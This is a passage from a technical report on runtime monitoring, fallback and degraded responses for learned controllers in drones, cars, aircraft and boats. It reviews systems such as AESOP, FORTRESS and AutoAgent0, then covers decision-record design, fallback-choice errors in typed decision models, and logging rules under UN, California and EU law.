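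Including the traffic behind the car in the margin would fix that error, but designers may leave out something else. Such an omission is more serious under strict priority than in normal operation, because no amount of task performance can outweigh the safety term. If a dirty lens makes the lane look even slightly more dangerous than the verge, and neither meets the car's safety threshold, the car will drive onto the verge.

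A well-chosen safety objective can also fail if it relies on wrong information. An aircraft that drops its task and maximizes its distance from both runway edges will steer for the centre. But if rain has shifted the network's position estimate by 5 metres, the aircraft will steer to a point 5 metres off the centre line. It will stay there, a metre from the limit, because it calculates that its safety margin is largest at that point.

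## Choosing a response in the time available

A system that can abstain, fall back or degrade has to choose among them while it is still moving. Detecting the problem, choosing a response and carrying it out all take time.

### The time budget

Suppose a hazard appears at time zero and will cause harm at time $t_{\text{harm}}$ unless the system responds. The response works only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{harm}}.$$

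The delay before the alarm, the time needed to choose a response and the time needed to carry it out ($t_{\text{act}}$) must all fit into the time before harm occurs ($t_{\text{harm}}$). The alarm and the decision therefore have to come before $t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{act}}$, the last safe moment to start the response.

Speed affects both sides of the inequality, because a faster car reaches an obstacle sooner and needs longer to stop. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second waits 3 seconds for a decision and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it covers 40 metres, 30 while waiting and 10 while braking. At 5 metres per second, it covers 17.5 metres.

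A car travelling at 10 metres per second can get most of this benefit by slowing to 5 as soon as the alarm comes. Slowing takes 1 second and 7.5 metres. The car then covers 10 metres in the remaining 2 seconds of waiting and 2.5 metres while stopping, for a total of 20 metres.

The same arithmetic gives the time available for a decision. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead and the alarm comes 0.4 seconds later, as SODA-MPC's alarms did when the pedestrian turned towards the car.

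| What the car does at the alarm | Time available for a decision |
|---|---|
| keeps going at 10 m/s | 1.6 s |
| slows to 5 m/s | 4.2 s |
| slows to 2.5 m/s | 7.9 s |

The car travels 4 metres before the alarm and needs 10 metres to brake, whether it brakes all at once or in two stages. That leaves 16 metres, which take longer to cover at a lower speed, so degrading first can give the car more time to abstain or fall back. A car that stops at once can wait indefinitely if it is safe to stop there.

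The alarm itself may come too late. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for vision-language-action models, compares the time of each alarm with the recoverability horizon, the point after which stepping in can no longer save the run. Every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the runs where both could be measured. Even an instant response to those alarms would have been too late, though the monitors were not necessarily slow, because the horizon often came early.

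### A rule for choosing

A system can abstain only if it has a safe way to wait for an answer. It can fall back only if it can still reach a recovery set using reliable measurements. It can degrade only if it is still competent enough to continue under tighter limits. Evidence of that competence should come from a source outside the model in doubt, such as the GPS monitor on the Collins aircraft.

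Until the last safe moment for starting the backup controller, the system can try any response that keeps the backup available. At that moment, it should start the backup unless it has already confirmed a better one. The following table applies this rule, which is the Simplex switching rule with decision time included. The system uses the first row that applies and checks again as conditions change.

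| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| No recovery set is within reach, and waiting is unsafe | take the action with the largest safety margin and alert a person |
| The last safe moment has come without a decision | fall back to an option chosen in advance |
| The system can wait safely | abstain: hold and ask for help |
| Trusted information is good enough to continue under tighter limits that keep a recovery set within reach | degrade, and use the extra time to decide |
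| None of the above, but a recovery set is within reach | fall back now |

The table combines ideas from Simplex, Fallback-Safe MPC, the Collins design and the systems described below. None of their designers proposed it in this form, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Some designers may want a different order. For example, if calling a person is expensive, a robot might degrade even when it could wait.

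On the wet runway, this rule makes the taxiing aircraft fall back and brake, because it cannot wait safely while rolling and has no trusted position estimate. If it also had a GPS monitor, it could slow down and continue.

### AESOP: deciding after the alarm

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system for hazards that depend on what a scene means. For example, a drone may locate its landing pad exactly, but it should not land there if the pad is on fire. Large language models can often recognize such hazards but take seconds to do so. AESOP therefore runs a fast check continuously and queries a slower model only when the check raises an alarm.

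For the fast check, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding $e_t$. AESOP compares it with embeddings $e_i$ stored from earlier normal operation. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. A scene unlike anything in the store therefore gets a high score. In most of the tests, the threshold was set so that 95% of the normal scenes scored below it. About one normal scene in 20 then triggers an alarm, but a false alarm usually causes only a slowdown and a query to the slower model.

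That model, a version of GPT in the experiments, receives a description of the scene and a list of possible interventions, such as landing in a field or a car park. It reasons about the danger and either picks an intervention or clears the alarm, so the drone continues its task.

While the model is reasoning, the planner has to keep the interventions possible. Like Fallback-Safe MPC, it computes a normal plan and recovery plans that all share their first action. AESOP also makes the recovery plans identical for the first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest time that the slow model may take:

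$$u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k} \quad \text{for all available options } i, j \text{ and } k = 0, \dots, K.$$

After the alarm, the drone follows this shared part, and the plans separate only when the answer is due. Each time the drone moves, the planner shortens the remaining wait by one step. The drone usually slows down during the wait, although no rule requires it to, because slowing down keeps more landing places within reach.

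Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the chosen recovery set at most $T+1$ steps after the alarm, where $T$ is the length of the plans. The proof assumes an exact model of the drone's motion, a valid set of plans at the start and an answer from the slow model within $K$ steps. It guarantees that at least one intervention is always available, but not that the slow model will have several to choose from.

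The fast check runs 18.8 times per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, taking 25 milliseconds for the object detector and 28 for the embedding. GPT-4, queried in the cloud and reasoning step by step, took 18.88 seconds, and the paper describes the fast check as a 357-fold speed-up. The full control loop, including the planner, runs about 10 times per second.

The fast check was also more accurate than GPT-4 in a text-only test with 18,400 air-taxi scenes. An embedding model with 110 million parameters classified 93% correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. The small model had stored scenes showing what was normal for this aircraft, and GPT-4 did not. In a driving simulator, however, the check depended heavily on the object detector. The best embedding model was 94% accurate with correct lists of objects, but only 70% accurate with the detector's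 lists.

The planner was tested in 500 simulated drone flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. The slow model was assumed to answer within 1.5 seconds.

| Planner | Reached the landing area that the language model chose |
|---|---|
| AESOP | 100% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC, waiting for the answer without allowing for the delay | 23% |
| Looks for a recovery plan only after the answer | 15% |

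In one flight, the drone using the second planner could still reach a grassy field when the alarm went off. It kept flying while the language model reasoned, and by the time the model chose the field, the drone could no longer reach it and crash-landed. (The original Fallback-Safe MPC starts its fallback at the alarm, so it doesn't have this delay.) AESOP's perfect score follows from the theorem, because the simulation satisfied the theorem's assumptions. The score measures whether the drone reached the chosen area, not whether the choice was good.

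On a real drone, AESOP landed on a spare box when another drone occupied its target, and went to a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. When it detected an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down, waited for the language model to dismiss the alarm and then landed as planned.

### FORTRESS: preparing answers before the alarm

AESOP's designers have to specify the recovery sets in advance, and its slow model starts running only after the alarm. FORTRESS, a later system from some of the same researchers, does the slow reasoning before the alarm (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*).

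During normal operation, FORTRESS looks for places the robot could go in an emergency. Engineers write general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A vision-language model marks matching places in the camera image, and FORTRESS uses depth measurements to locate them on a map. Another model lists dangers the robot might meet, such as high temperature or injury to a worker. FORTRESS stores the places and dangers for later use.

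After an alarm, the system compares the embedding of each possible location's description with the embedding of every danger on the list. The distance between two embeddings is one minus their cosine similarity. A location counts as unsafe if its distance from any danger is below that danger's threshold. The thresholds come from descriptions of safe scenes. For example, a designer could set each one so that 95% of the safe scenes are farther from the danger than the threshold. A planner then looks for a path that avoids the unsafe locations and leads to one of the stored places. If it finds none, it tries another place.

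Ganai and colleagues timed each step on a real drone.

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find emergency goals | normal operation | 5.82 s |
| List failure modes | normal operation or offline | 3.68 to 15.65 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the thresholds | normal operation or offline | 3.91 to 5.43 s |
| Check safety | after the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | after the alarm | 1.28 s |

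Preparing in advance reduces the time the drone needs after the alarm to about 1.3 seconds, from nearly 15 seconds even with the fastest models. That would just fit into the 1.6 seconds the car has at 10 metres per second, but the planning time had a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds, so it would sometimes overrun. FORTRESS also lacks AESOP's shared plans, and nothing guarantees that the drone can still reach a stored roof when the alarm comes.

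The safety check can recognize hazardous combinations. In a room under construction, a four-legged robot classified a person and a ladder as safe separately, but a person standing on a ladder as a risk of injury. The next table gives the balanced accuracy with three embedding models. The last column shows the best result from querying a reasoning model at run time, which took 0.49 to 3.23 seconds.

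| Test | Voyage AI | Qwen2 | OpenAI | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat (synthetic descriptions) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle (synthetic descriptions) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Four-legged robot (real data) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

FORTRESS had the best result in all three tests, but each time with a different embedding model. With the wrong one, it did worse than the reasoning models. Designers therefore need labelled examples of danger from their own setting to choose the embedding model, although they can set the thresholds using only safe examples.

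In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe way to land on a roof in more than 90% of cases. It failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner based on AESOP, which did not check for such dangers along its route, flew close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Another method avoided all objects, dangerous or not, and often found no route. A real drone using FORTRESS landed on a garden roof and avoided roofs with a fire, parked vehicles or construction work.

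### When the answer comes late

For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, longer than 95% of the response times. About one answer in 20 would therefore arrive too late, although none did in their flights. The theorem does not cover late answers, and they leave open what the drone should do if one occurs. Every option the planner has kept is still available at the end of the wait, so designers can choose one in advance as the default, such as the holding zone.

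A successor for boats, described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), has such a default. The system overlays up to 15 short paths across open water on the camera image and has a vision-language model pick one. If the call times out or the answer is invalid, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator. The paths are fixed on the map when the alarm goes off, so a late answer still refers to the same stretch of water.

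Delays are still long in late 2026. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a system for simulated cars, gives response times for 20 requests to each of three models.

| Model | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 s | 6.82 s |
| Opus 5 | 4.69 s | 6.39 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, run locally | 8.89 s | 9.68 s |

In the earlier example, a car that slows to 5 metres per second has 4.2 seconds, less than the median answer time of any of these models. At 2.5 metres per second it has 7.9 seconds, enough for about 95% of the answers from GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5, but not for a typical answer from Qwen.

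A narrower task can take much less time. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) covers monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a check took a median of 3.75 seconds, so the monitor could check only about one plan in 38. With a faster model, Jev 1.14, it ran about ten checks per second. If the slow stage is a conventional planner, the delay can be a few hundredths of a second. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a 0.2-millisecond check determines when a fast policy should hand over to such a planner. On one group of simulated tasks, this cut the average time per step from 27.3 to 12.2 milliseconds.

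Another approach is to give late advice less weight. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes a robot whose planner proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second, while a vision-language model's choice of path arrives 1 to 2 seconds late. The robot favours new paths that resemble the chosen one rather than following the old path itself, and this preference fades as the choice gets older.

Waiting much longer may improve the answer only slightly. On 40 harbour scenes, Christensen and colleagues scored how well each model recognized the hazard, its implications and a suitable action. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds, and the slowest setting of GPT-5 scored 0.87 in 59 seconds. A boat moving at 1 knot travels about 3 metres in the shorter time and 30 metres in the longer.

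A person may respond no faster than a model. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which a person could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over control. In their own sea trial, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and then an operator took control and docked the boat. The trial had only five runs, and the researchers raised the alarm by hand.

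### When the slow model chooses wrongly

A planner that keeps every option open does not ensure that the system chooses the right one. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for an intervention in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Errors in the two stages also compound. If the fast check catches 90% of dangerous scenes and the slow model flags 89% of those, the system responds to about 80% of dangerous scenes.

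Choosing an action seems harder than describing the hazard. In the harbour scenes, Christensen and colleagues asked at least 11 people per scene which paths were acceptable. The best model chose an acceptable option in 68% of the scenes (95% confidence interval 52% to 80%). Holding position, the boat's default, was acceptable in 45%. When a nearby vessel is on fire, for instance, moving away may be safer.

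AutoAgent0 adds a separate check on the chosen response. A driving model proposes paths, and fixed rules accept or reject them. If the rules reject every path, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre such as braking, going around an obstacle or reversing. The same rules check the resulting path, and if they reject it, the vision-language model can use the reasons to try again. If three attempts fail, the car brakes. The table shows results from simulated routes with rare hazards.

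| What happens when the rules reject every path | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| No rules (driving model alone) | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Full AutoAgent0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Adding manoeuvres without a good way to choose among them led to four times as many collisions as braking. The full system completed the most routes, but it still had almost three times as many collisions as braking. A designer who puts safety first might prefer braking, at least if a person can help the stopped car. The results also don't show that the system can decide in time on a real road, because one second of simulated driving took about 17 seconds of computing in a timing test with Qwen.

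*AutoAgent0* includes a comparison with a version of AESOP adapted for driving. The adapted version completed only 48.8% of the routes, while the driving model alone completed 63.8% of the same routes. AESOP probably intervened too often for the car to make progress. Giving it AutoAgent0's manoeuvres raised its completion rate to 61.3%. AutoAgent0's developers made the adaptation, so this is weak evidence against AESOP in general, but it suggests that a method that works for a drone with several landing places may not work as well in traffic.

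A cautious first action can leave time to correct an error. In one run, GPT-6 Astra misjudged the motion of a vehicle blocking the road. The model had its car brake and wait, then recognized that the other vehicle was stationary and chose a way around it. In the same situation, Qwen kept misreading the scene and switched between creeping forward and swerving left, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout.

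### Hazards missing from the list

AESOP can choose only from interventions that its designers have prepared. This suits a drone with known landing places. In lecture notes that use AESOP as a case study, Bajcsy (2026) says that recovery zones are a less natural fit for robot arms.

FORTRESS can find new places to go, but engineers still write the strategies, and its safety check depends on the list of dangers. Ganai and colleagues tested lists of 1 to 50 entries, measuring how often the check rated a dangerous description as riskier than a safe one. This rate generally rose with longer lists and then levelled off, and it was consistently above 95% for OpenAI's embedding model. Broad entries help, since "high temperature" can cover both a burning roof and a hot engine. But the test descriptions were synthetic, and a good average does not show how the check handles a hazard unlike anything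 on the list.

The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly argues that safety rules written by language models protect only against the hazards they cover, so a robot may need to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon.

Some systems can detect when a risk is missing from their stored list. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot arm that looks up stored risks for pairs of objects. Retrieving eight stored entries took less than 0.02 milliseconds. When the researchers removed the entry for a hot soldering iron and a power drill, the system detected the missing entry and queried a language model, which took a median of 2.11 seconds. FORTRESS cannot detect a missing danger, because its check compares every scene with the dangers on its list and counts the scene as safe if it is far from all of them.

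AESOP's fast check instead measures how far a scene is from the robot's past experience. A hazard missing from FORTRESS's list could still be far from every stored safe scene. A system that combined the two checks could therefore treat a landing place as safe only if it is far from the known dangers and close to something the robot has already handled safely. It would reject some harmless new places, and in an unfamiliar city it might reject every roof, so it would still need a default for when no place passes both checks.

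## Recording the response as an ordinary output

A system has to communicate its chosen response to the rest of its software. Programmers often handle rare problems with an *exception*, which interrupts the normal routine and jumps to separate error-handling code. The controller can instead treat the response as an ordinary output, returning the same kind of message at every step, with or without an alarm.

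### One format for every step

In the notation of the control loop, the message is a pair

$$o_t = (k_t, u_t), \qquad k_t \in \{\text{act},\ \text{abstain},\ \text{fall back},\ \text{degrade}\},$$

where $k_t$ names the response and $u_t$ is the command for the actuators. The message always contains a command, even when the controller abstains. Programmers call such an output *typed*, since $k_t$ can only take values from a fixed list. In many programming languages, the compiler can reject a component that handles only three of the four values.

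This format makes the responses easier to test. Engineers can feed the system a recorded image of a rainy runway and check that it returns "fall back", just as they check its steering on a clear day. The code that writes and reads the message also runs at every step, whereas an exception handler for an event that occurs on one trip in 1,000 almost never runs.

The pilot's display, the brakes and a remote operator's screen can all receive the same message, so none of them has to infer the system's state from a sudden lack of output. Engineers can count how often each response occurs and compare that with the number of steps at which the system acted normally. When they retrain the network, they can retrieve every step that led to an alarm.

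The main drawbacks are the added engineering effort and storage. Every component that reads the message has to handle every response, so adding a fifth response means changing them all. If a message takes 500 bytes and the controller makes ten decisions a second, an hour of operation produces 18 megabytes. Adding a 1-megabyte image to each message brings that to 36 gigabytes, so designers will be tempted to keep images only around alarms. The system also still has to handle exceptions, because a program that crashes returns no message. It needs a timer that starts the backup controller when a message fails to arrive.

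### A sample decision record

A decision record adds the reasons and the result to this message. Suppose it starts to rain 20 seconds into a run of the taxiing aircraft, which has no GPS monitor. The record could look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 20.1 s after the start |
| Measured speed | 5.0 m/s |
| Network's estimate | 2.4 m right of the centre line |
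| Proposed action | steer 4° left, hold 5 m/s |
| Anomaly score and threshold | 0.41, threshold 0.30 |
| Response chosen | fall back |
| Executed action | straighten the wheels, brake at 1 m/s² |
| Options rejected | abstain: cannot wait safely while rolling; degrade: no trusted position estimate |
| Software version | network 3.2, monitor 1.4, calibration 7, backup controller 2.0 |
| Outcome (added later) | stopped after 12.5 m, 1.1 m left of the centre line |
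| Review (added later) | estimate was off by 2.8 m, so the alarm was correct |

On a clear morning, the same fields would show a score below the threshold, the response "act" and two identical actions.

The last two entries are separate because the system could not have known them at the time. An engineer judging the decision needs to see what information the system had, and a record edited in hindsight no longer shows this. The rejected options help locate errors in the choice itself. For example, if the aircraft did have a working GPS monitor, the entry "no trusted position estimate" would point to a fault in the selection logic. A system like FORTRESS could also list the hazard that ruled out each landing place.

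The version numbers matter because a score of 0.41 from one autoencoder isn't comparable to 0.41 from another. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) survey what they call physical recursive self-improvement, in which robots use their own experience to improve both their skills and the way they learn. They want records that link each version of a robot to the physical conditions, interventions and outcomes behind its safety assessment.

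Their argument applies to any controller that engineers retrain. If $V_k$ is a safety violation in round $k$ and $\delta_k$ is a limit on its probability, then

$$\text{Prob}(\text{a violation in any of } K \text{ rounds}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k.$$

With 20 rounds of retraining and a limit of 0.5% for each, the total risk could be as high as 10%. The rounds need not be independent, but each limit must be valid for that round's network version and conditions. Without version numbers, engineers could easily apply a limit from the old network's records to the new one.

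### Why proposed and executed actions must stay separate

A log of only the executed actions records the behavior of the whole system, including the backup controller and any safety filter, so it shows little about the learned controller. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy.

Suppose one learned controller proposes an unsafe action at one step in 1,000, and another at one step in 10. A safety filter corrects every unsafe proposal during testing, so neither log of executed actions shows a problem. If the filter later fails 1% of the times it is needed, the first controller causes about 10 unsafe actions per million steps and the second about 1,000. In a real case, the pendulum controllers that Phan and colleagues trained without a penalty proposed unsafe actions, but the executed actions were safe.

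The comparison should also cover small corrections. A safety filter may change a steering command by half a degree while the response is still recorded as "act". If these corrections become larger or more frequent after an update, the learned controller may be getting worse, even if the number of fallbacks stays the same.

Unrecorded human help can mislead in the same way. Zhou and colleagues point out that leaving interventions out of the records can make a policy look safe on its own when people were helping it. If a robot completes 95 of 100 runs but a person stepped in during 30 of those 95, it completed 65 unaided. They also want emergency stops kept distinct from demonstrations of successful behavior. Otherwise, a network trained to copy every human action in the log might learn to halt wherever someone once pressed the stop button.

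Their warning about alarm thresholds applies to the number of interventions, which managers are likely to watch. A team that wants fewer interventions may simply raise the threshold. In the earlier example with 99 faulty runs, moving it from the fifth-lowest to the twentieth-lowest stored score would reduce the number of stops but raise the share of missed faults from about 5% to about 20%. This would look like progress in a report that contains only the number of interventions. Because each record includes the score and threshold, a reviewer can tell whether the network improved or the monitor became less sensitive.

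### When a model picks the fallback from a list

In AESOP and its successor for boats, a language or vision-language model picks the response from a list. Including a fallback in the list lets the model choose it, but the model may still pick another option. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on *typed decision models*, which return one option from a fixed list, with scores, instead of writing free text. Jev, the fast model in the earlier driving monitor, is one such model.

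The researchers gave each model a short text, a full set of categories and 16 options. Fifteen options stood for one category each, and the last, "Other", covered all the other categories. For example, the text "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" belongs to the distance category. In one version of the task, distance had its own option. In the other, the researchers replaced that option with mountains, so the correct answer became "Other".

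They also worded the fallback rule in two logically equivalent ways. One listed every category that "Other" covered, and the other defined it as any category without its own option. Each text therefore produced four requests, and a model passed only if it answered all four correctly. This design catches models that always choose the fallback and models that never do.

Xie and colleagues tested four models with 4 billion parameters each on general requests (450 texts from CLINC150), banking requests (385 from BANKING77) and factual questions (500 from TREC50). Each cell shows how often the model chose the fallback when it should have, first with the listed categories and then with the exclusion wording, followed by the share of texts with all four answers correct.

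| Model | CLINC150 | BANKING77 | TREC50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-Decision | 69% / 76% / 52% | 74% / 68% / 51% | 59% / 23% / 18% |
| Kev | 94% / 93% / 80% | 96% / 98% / 81% | 88% / 74% / 64% |
| SemIf | 79% / 93% / 58% | 89% / 88% / 58% | 73% / 60% / 46% |
| JevK5 | 57% / 59% / 41% | 54% / 47% / 34% | 58% / 24% / 21% |

When the correct category had its own option, the models were right 70% to 94% of the time. Failure to understand the text does not fully explain the weaker results on fallbacks. In a separate task, Intern-Decision correctly classified 329 of the 500 factual questions. On those questions, it picked the right option 98% of the time when the category was listed. When the category was missing, it chose the fallback only 23% of the time with the exclusion wording. For example, it chose mountains for the question about Aspen.

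Even giving the models the correct category did not solve the problem. On the factual questions, JevK5 then made no errors when the category had its own option. When it didn't, JevK5 chose the fallback 71% of the time with the listed categories and 15% with the exclusion wording. Kev did much better in another test, handling both versions of the banking task correctly at least 98% of the time when given the category without the text.

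The wording could also change individual answers with little change in the average. On CLINC150, JevK5's success rates with the two wordings differed by less than 2 percentage points, yet a third of its answers changed. The fallback's position in the list also had a large effect: compared with the listed categories, the exclusion wording made JevK5 do 41 points worse when the fallback came first and 35 points better when it came eleventh. Larger models within a family chose the fallback correctly more often, but the gap between the two wordings did not consistently shrink.

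One experiment came closer to a controller's choice between acting quickly and waiting for a slower, better answer. The researchers supplied the expected quality of both answers, the extra cost $c$ of the slow one and the weight $\lambda$ to put on that cost. The model should defer to the slow system if

$$q_{\text{slow}} - \lambda c > q_{\text{fast}}.$$

In one case, $q_{\text{fast}}$ was 0.80, $q_{\text{slow}}$ was 0.95, $c$ was 0.20 and $\lambda$ was 0.50. The slow answer was worth 0.85 after subtracting the penalty $\lambda c$, so deferring was correct, but Kev chose the fast answer. For each of 128 texts, the researchers made two requests that differed only in $\lambda$, so that the fast answer was right in one and the slow answer in the other. None of the four models got both requests right for any text. SemIf and JevK5 always chose the fast answer. When the researchers supplied the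 result of the calculation, Kev and JevK5 were right every time, while SemIf still got fewer than half of the pairs right.

Having ordinary code apply the rule helped. When Intern-Decision only named each factual question's category and fixed code mapped that category to an option, it handled both versions of the task correctly for 66% of the questions, up from 21% with the exclusion wording. It still sent 23% of the questions to the fallback when they had an option of their own, because it misclassified them. Adjusting the model's threshold for choosing the fallback produced a similar trade-off. Correct fallbacks rose from 23% to 76%, but unnecessary ones rose from 1% to 21%.

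These were short English texts with known categories, and no model controlled a machine, so the error rates do not carry over to robots. But the result is a good reason to use fixed code for the final mapping from situation to response wherever designers can write down the rule. Training can make a model abstain more often, as in the mathematics and Minesweeper experiments, but it does not guarantee that the model will apply a given rule correctly. Engineers could also use the paired design to test controllers. For example, they could give the taxiing system the same rainy image twice, once with a working GPS monitor and once without, and check that the response changes from "degrade" to "fall back".

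### Which rates to compute

With a record for every step, engineers can calculate four basic rates. They should count alarms by run, because a single burst of rain can trigger hundreds of alarms in consecutive steps.

| Rate | What to count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | runs with an alarm | all runs |
| False alarms | runs with an alarm but no fault | all runs without a fault |
| Missed detections | runs with a fault but no alarm in time | all runs with a fault |
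| Time in each response | seconds spent in that response | total seconds of operation |

Suppose an aircraft makes 10,000 runs and its monitor raises an alarm in 300 of them. Engineers review these 300 runs and find a real fault in 200, so two thirds of the alarms were correct. This figure doesn't measure missed detections, which lead to no intervention and are all among the 9,700 runs without an alarm.

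To estimate the number of missed faults, the engineers need an independent measurement of the aircraft's position in a random sample of the runs where the monitor raised no alarm. If they check 500 and find a fault in 5, the rate is 1%, which suggests about 97 missed faults. The monitor would then have missed about a third of all faults (97 out of 297). The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 53%. An operator who keeps images only around alarms cannot do this check. Keeping a random sample of ordinary steps as well would make the check possible and take less storage than keeping everything.

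Low false-alarm rates can be just as misleading. Xie and colleagues adjusted their models to fall back unnecessarily at most 5% of the time. The models met this target with both wordings in nine of twelve model-dataset combinations, but as few as 3.6% of texts had all four answers correct.

False alarms are easier to find than missed detections, but once the aircraft has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had continued. Engineers can check whether the network's estimate was wrong at the time of the alarm. They can also replay the proposed action in a simulator, which is another reason to store it, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

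The time spent in each response shows how much it disrupts normal operation. Ten stops of 30 seconds and one stop of 5 minutes take the same total time, but they have different causes and effects on traffic, so engineers need the count as well as the duration. Many very short responses in a row are a sign of chatter. Zhou and colleagues would also record near misses, the delay before each intervention and how often recovery succeeds. They would include trials of new versions still in development, because those carry physical risk too.

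### What the law requires

Operators of automated vehicles must record some of this information by law, although the rules focus on crashes and stoppages. One reason is to help reconstruct accidents. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an industry standard, notes that without a human driver, the driving system may be the only source of evidence about a collision.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane but can ask the driver to take over. The regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to meeting reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the responsible UN working party agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control of the car. Investigators may also use the data to settle questions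 of liability.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would require a data storage system and continuous performance monitoring after vehicles go on sale. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on July 28, and it will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the official notice. UN guidance from April 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for time-stamped entries when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain or carries out a fallback response. A correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event, such as a collision, to 7 seconds after it.

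Before California changed its rules on April 28, 2026, companies testing automated vehicles had to report every *disengagement*, meaning every time the automated mode switched off because of a failure or because safety required it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that reports on immobilizations, system failures, hard braking and distance driven have replaced the disengagement reports. The comparison covers the California, UN and EU rules.

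| Rule | Events it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | switching on and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency and minimum-risk manoeuvres, severe failures, collisions | ordinary decisions between these events |
| Draft UN regulation and guidance | switching on and off, leaving the operating domain, fallback responses; detailed data around collisions and other triggers | detailed data when nothing triggers a recording |
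| California, test vehicles | collisions, takeovers after system failures, immobilizations, hard braking, distance driven | precautionary takeovers without a system failure, gentle slowdowns |
| California, deployed vehicles | collisions, immobilizations or system failures (depending on the level of automation), distance driven | hard braking as well |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use | a fixed list of events for vehicles or robots |

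California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles requires a report on hard braking only if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car in the earlier examples brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared, so even its emergency stops would not have to be reported. The report must give the type of object that triggered the braking, and one permitted answer is "no recognized object". Reports with that answer are probably the closest thing to a public record of false alarms.

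An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless vehicle cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it. The report includes how long the vehicle stood still, how it got moving again and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A car that stops because its controller is uncertain, receives advice from remote staff and then drives on by itself seems to fall outside this definition, so successful abstentions may go unreported. However, the form lists a command from a remote assistant among the ways of clearing the lane.

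A test driver's takeover now meets the definition only if a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The old definition also covered takeovers needed for safety. An unfamiliar input can cause a system to make errors even when every part is working, so the new wording may exclude some of the cases most relevant to this report. Companies must still report every takeover after a malfunction of this kind, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

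California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires quarterly reports for deployed vehicles, while most types of test data must be reported monthly. It also requires a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The department can request the braking and steering commands that the driving system issued. None of the listed data separates what the learned controller proposed from what the vehicle did, and the reports don't include missed detections that lead to no crash, hard stop or takeover.

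Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but this does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act left cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws, which are to take the Act's requirements into account. For products that Article 12 does cover, a decision record like the one for the taxiing aircraft would be a reasonable way to comply, but the article's wording is general enough that a manufacturer could also argue that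 a much less detailed log is enough.

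## What driverless cars on public roads have shown

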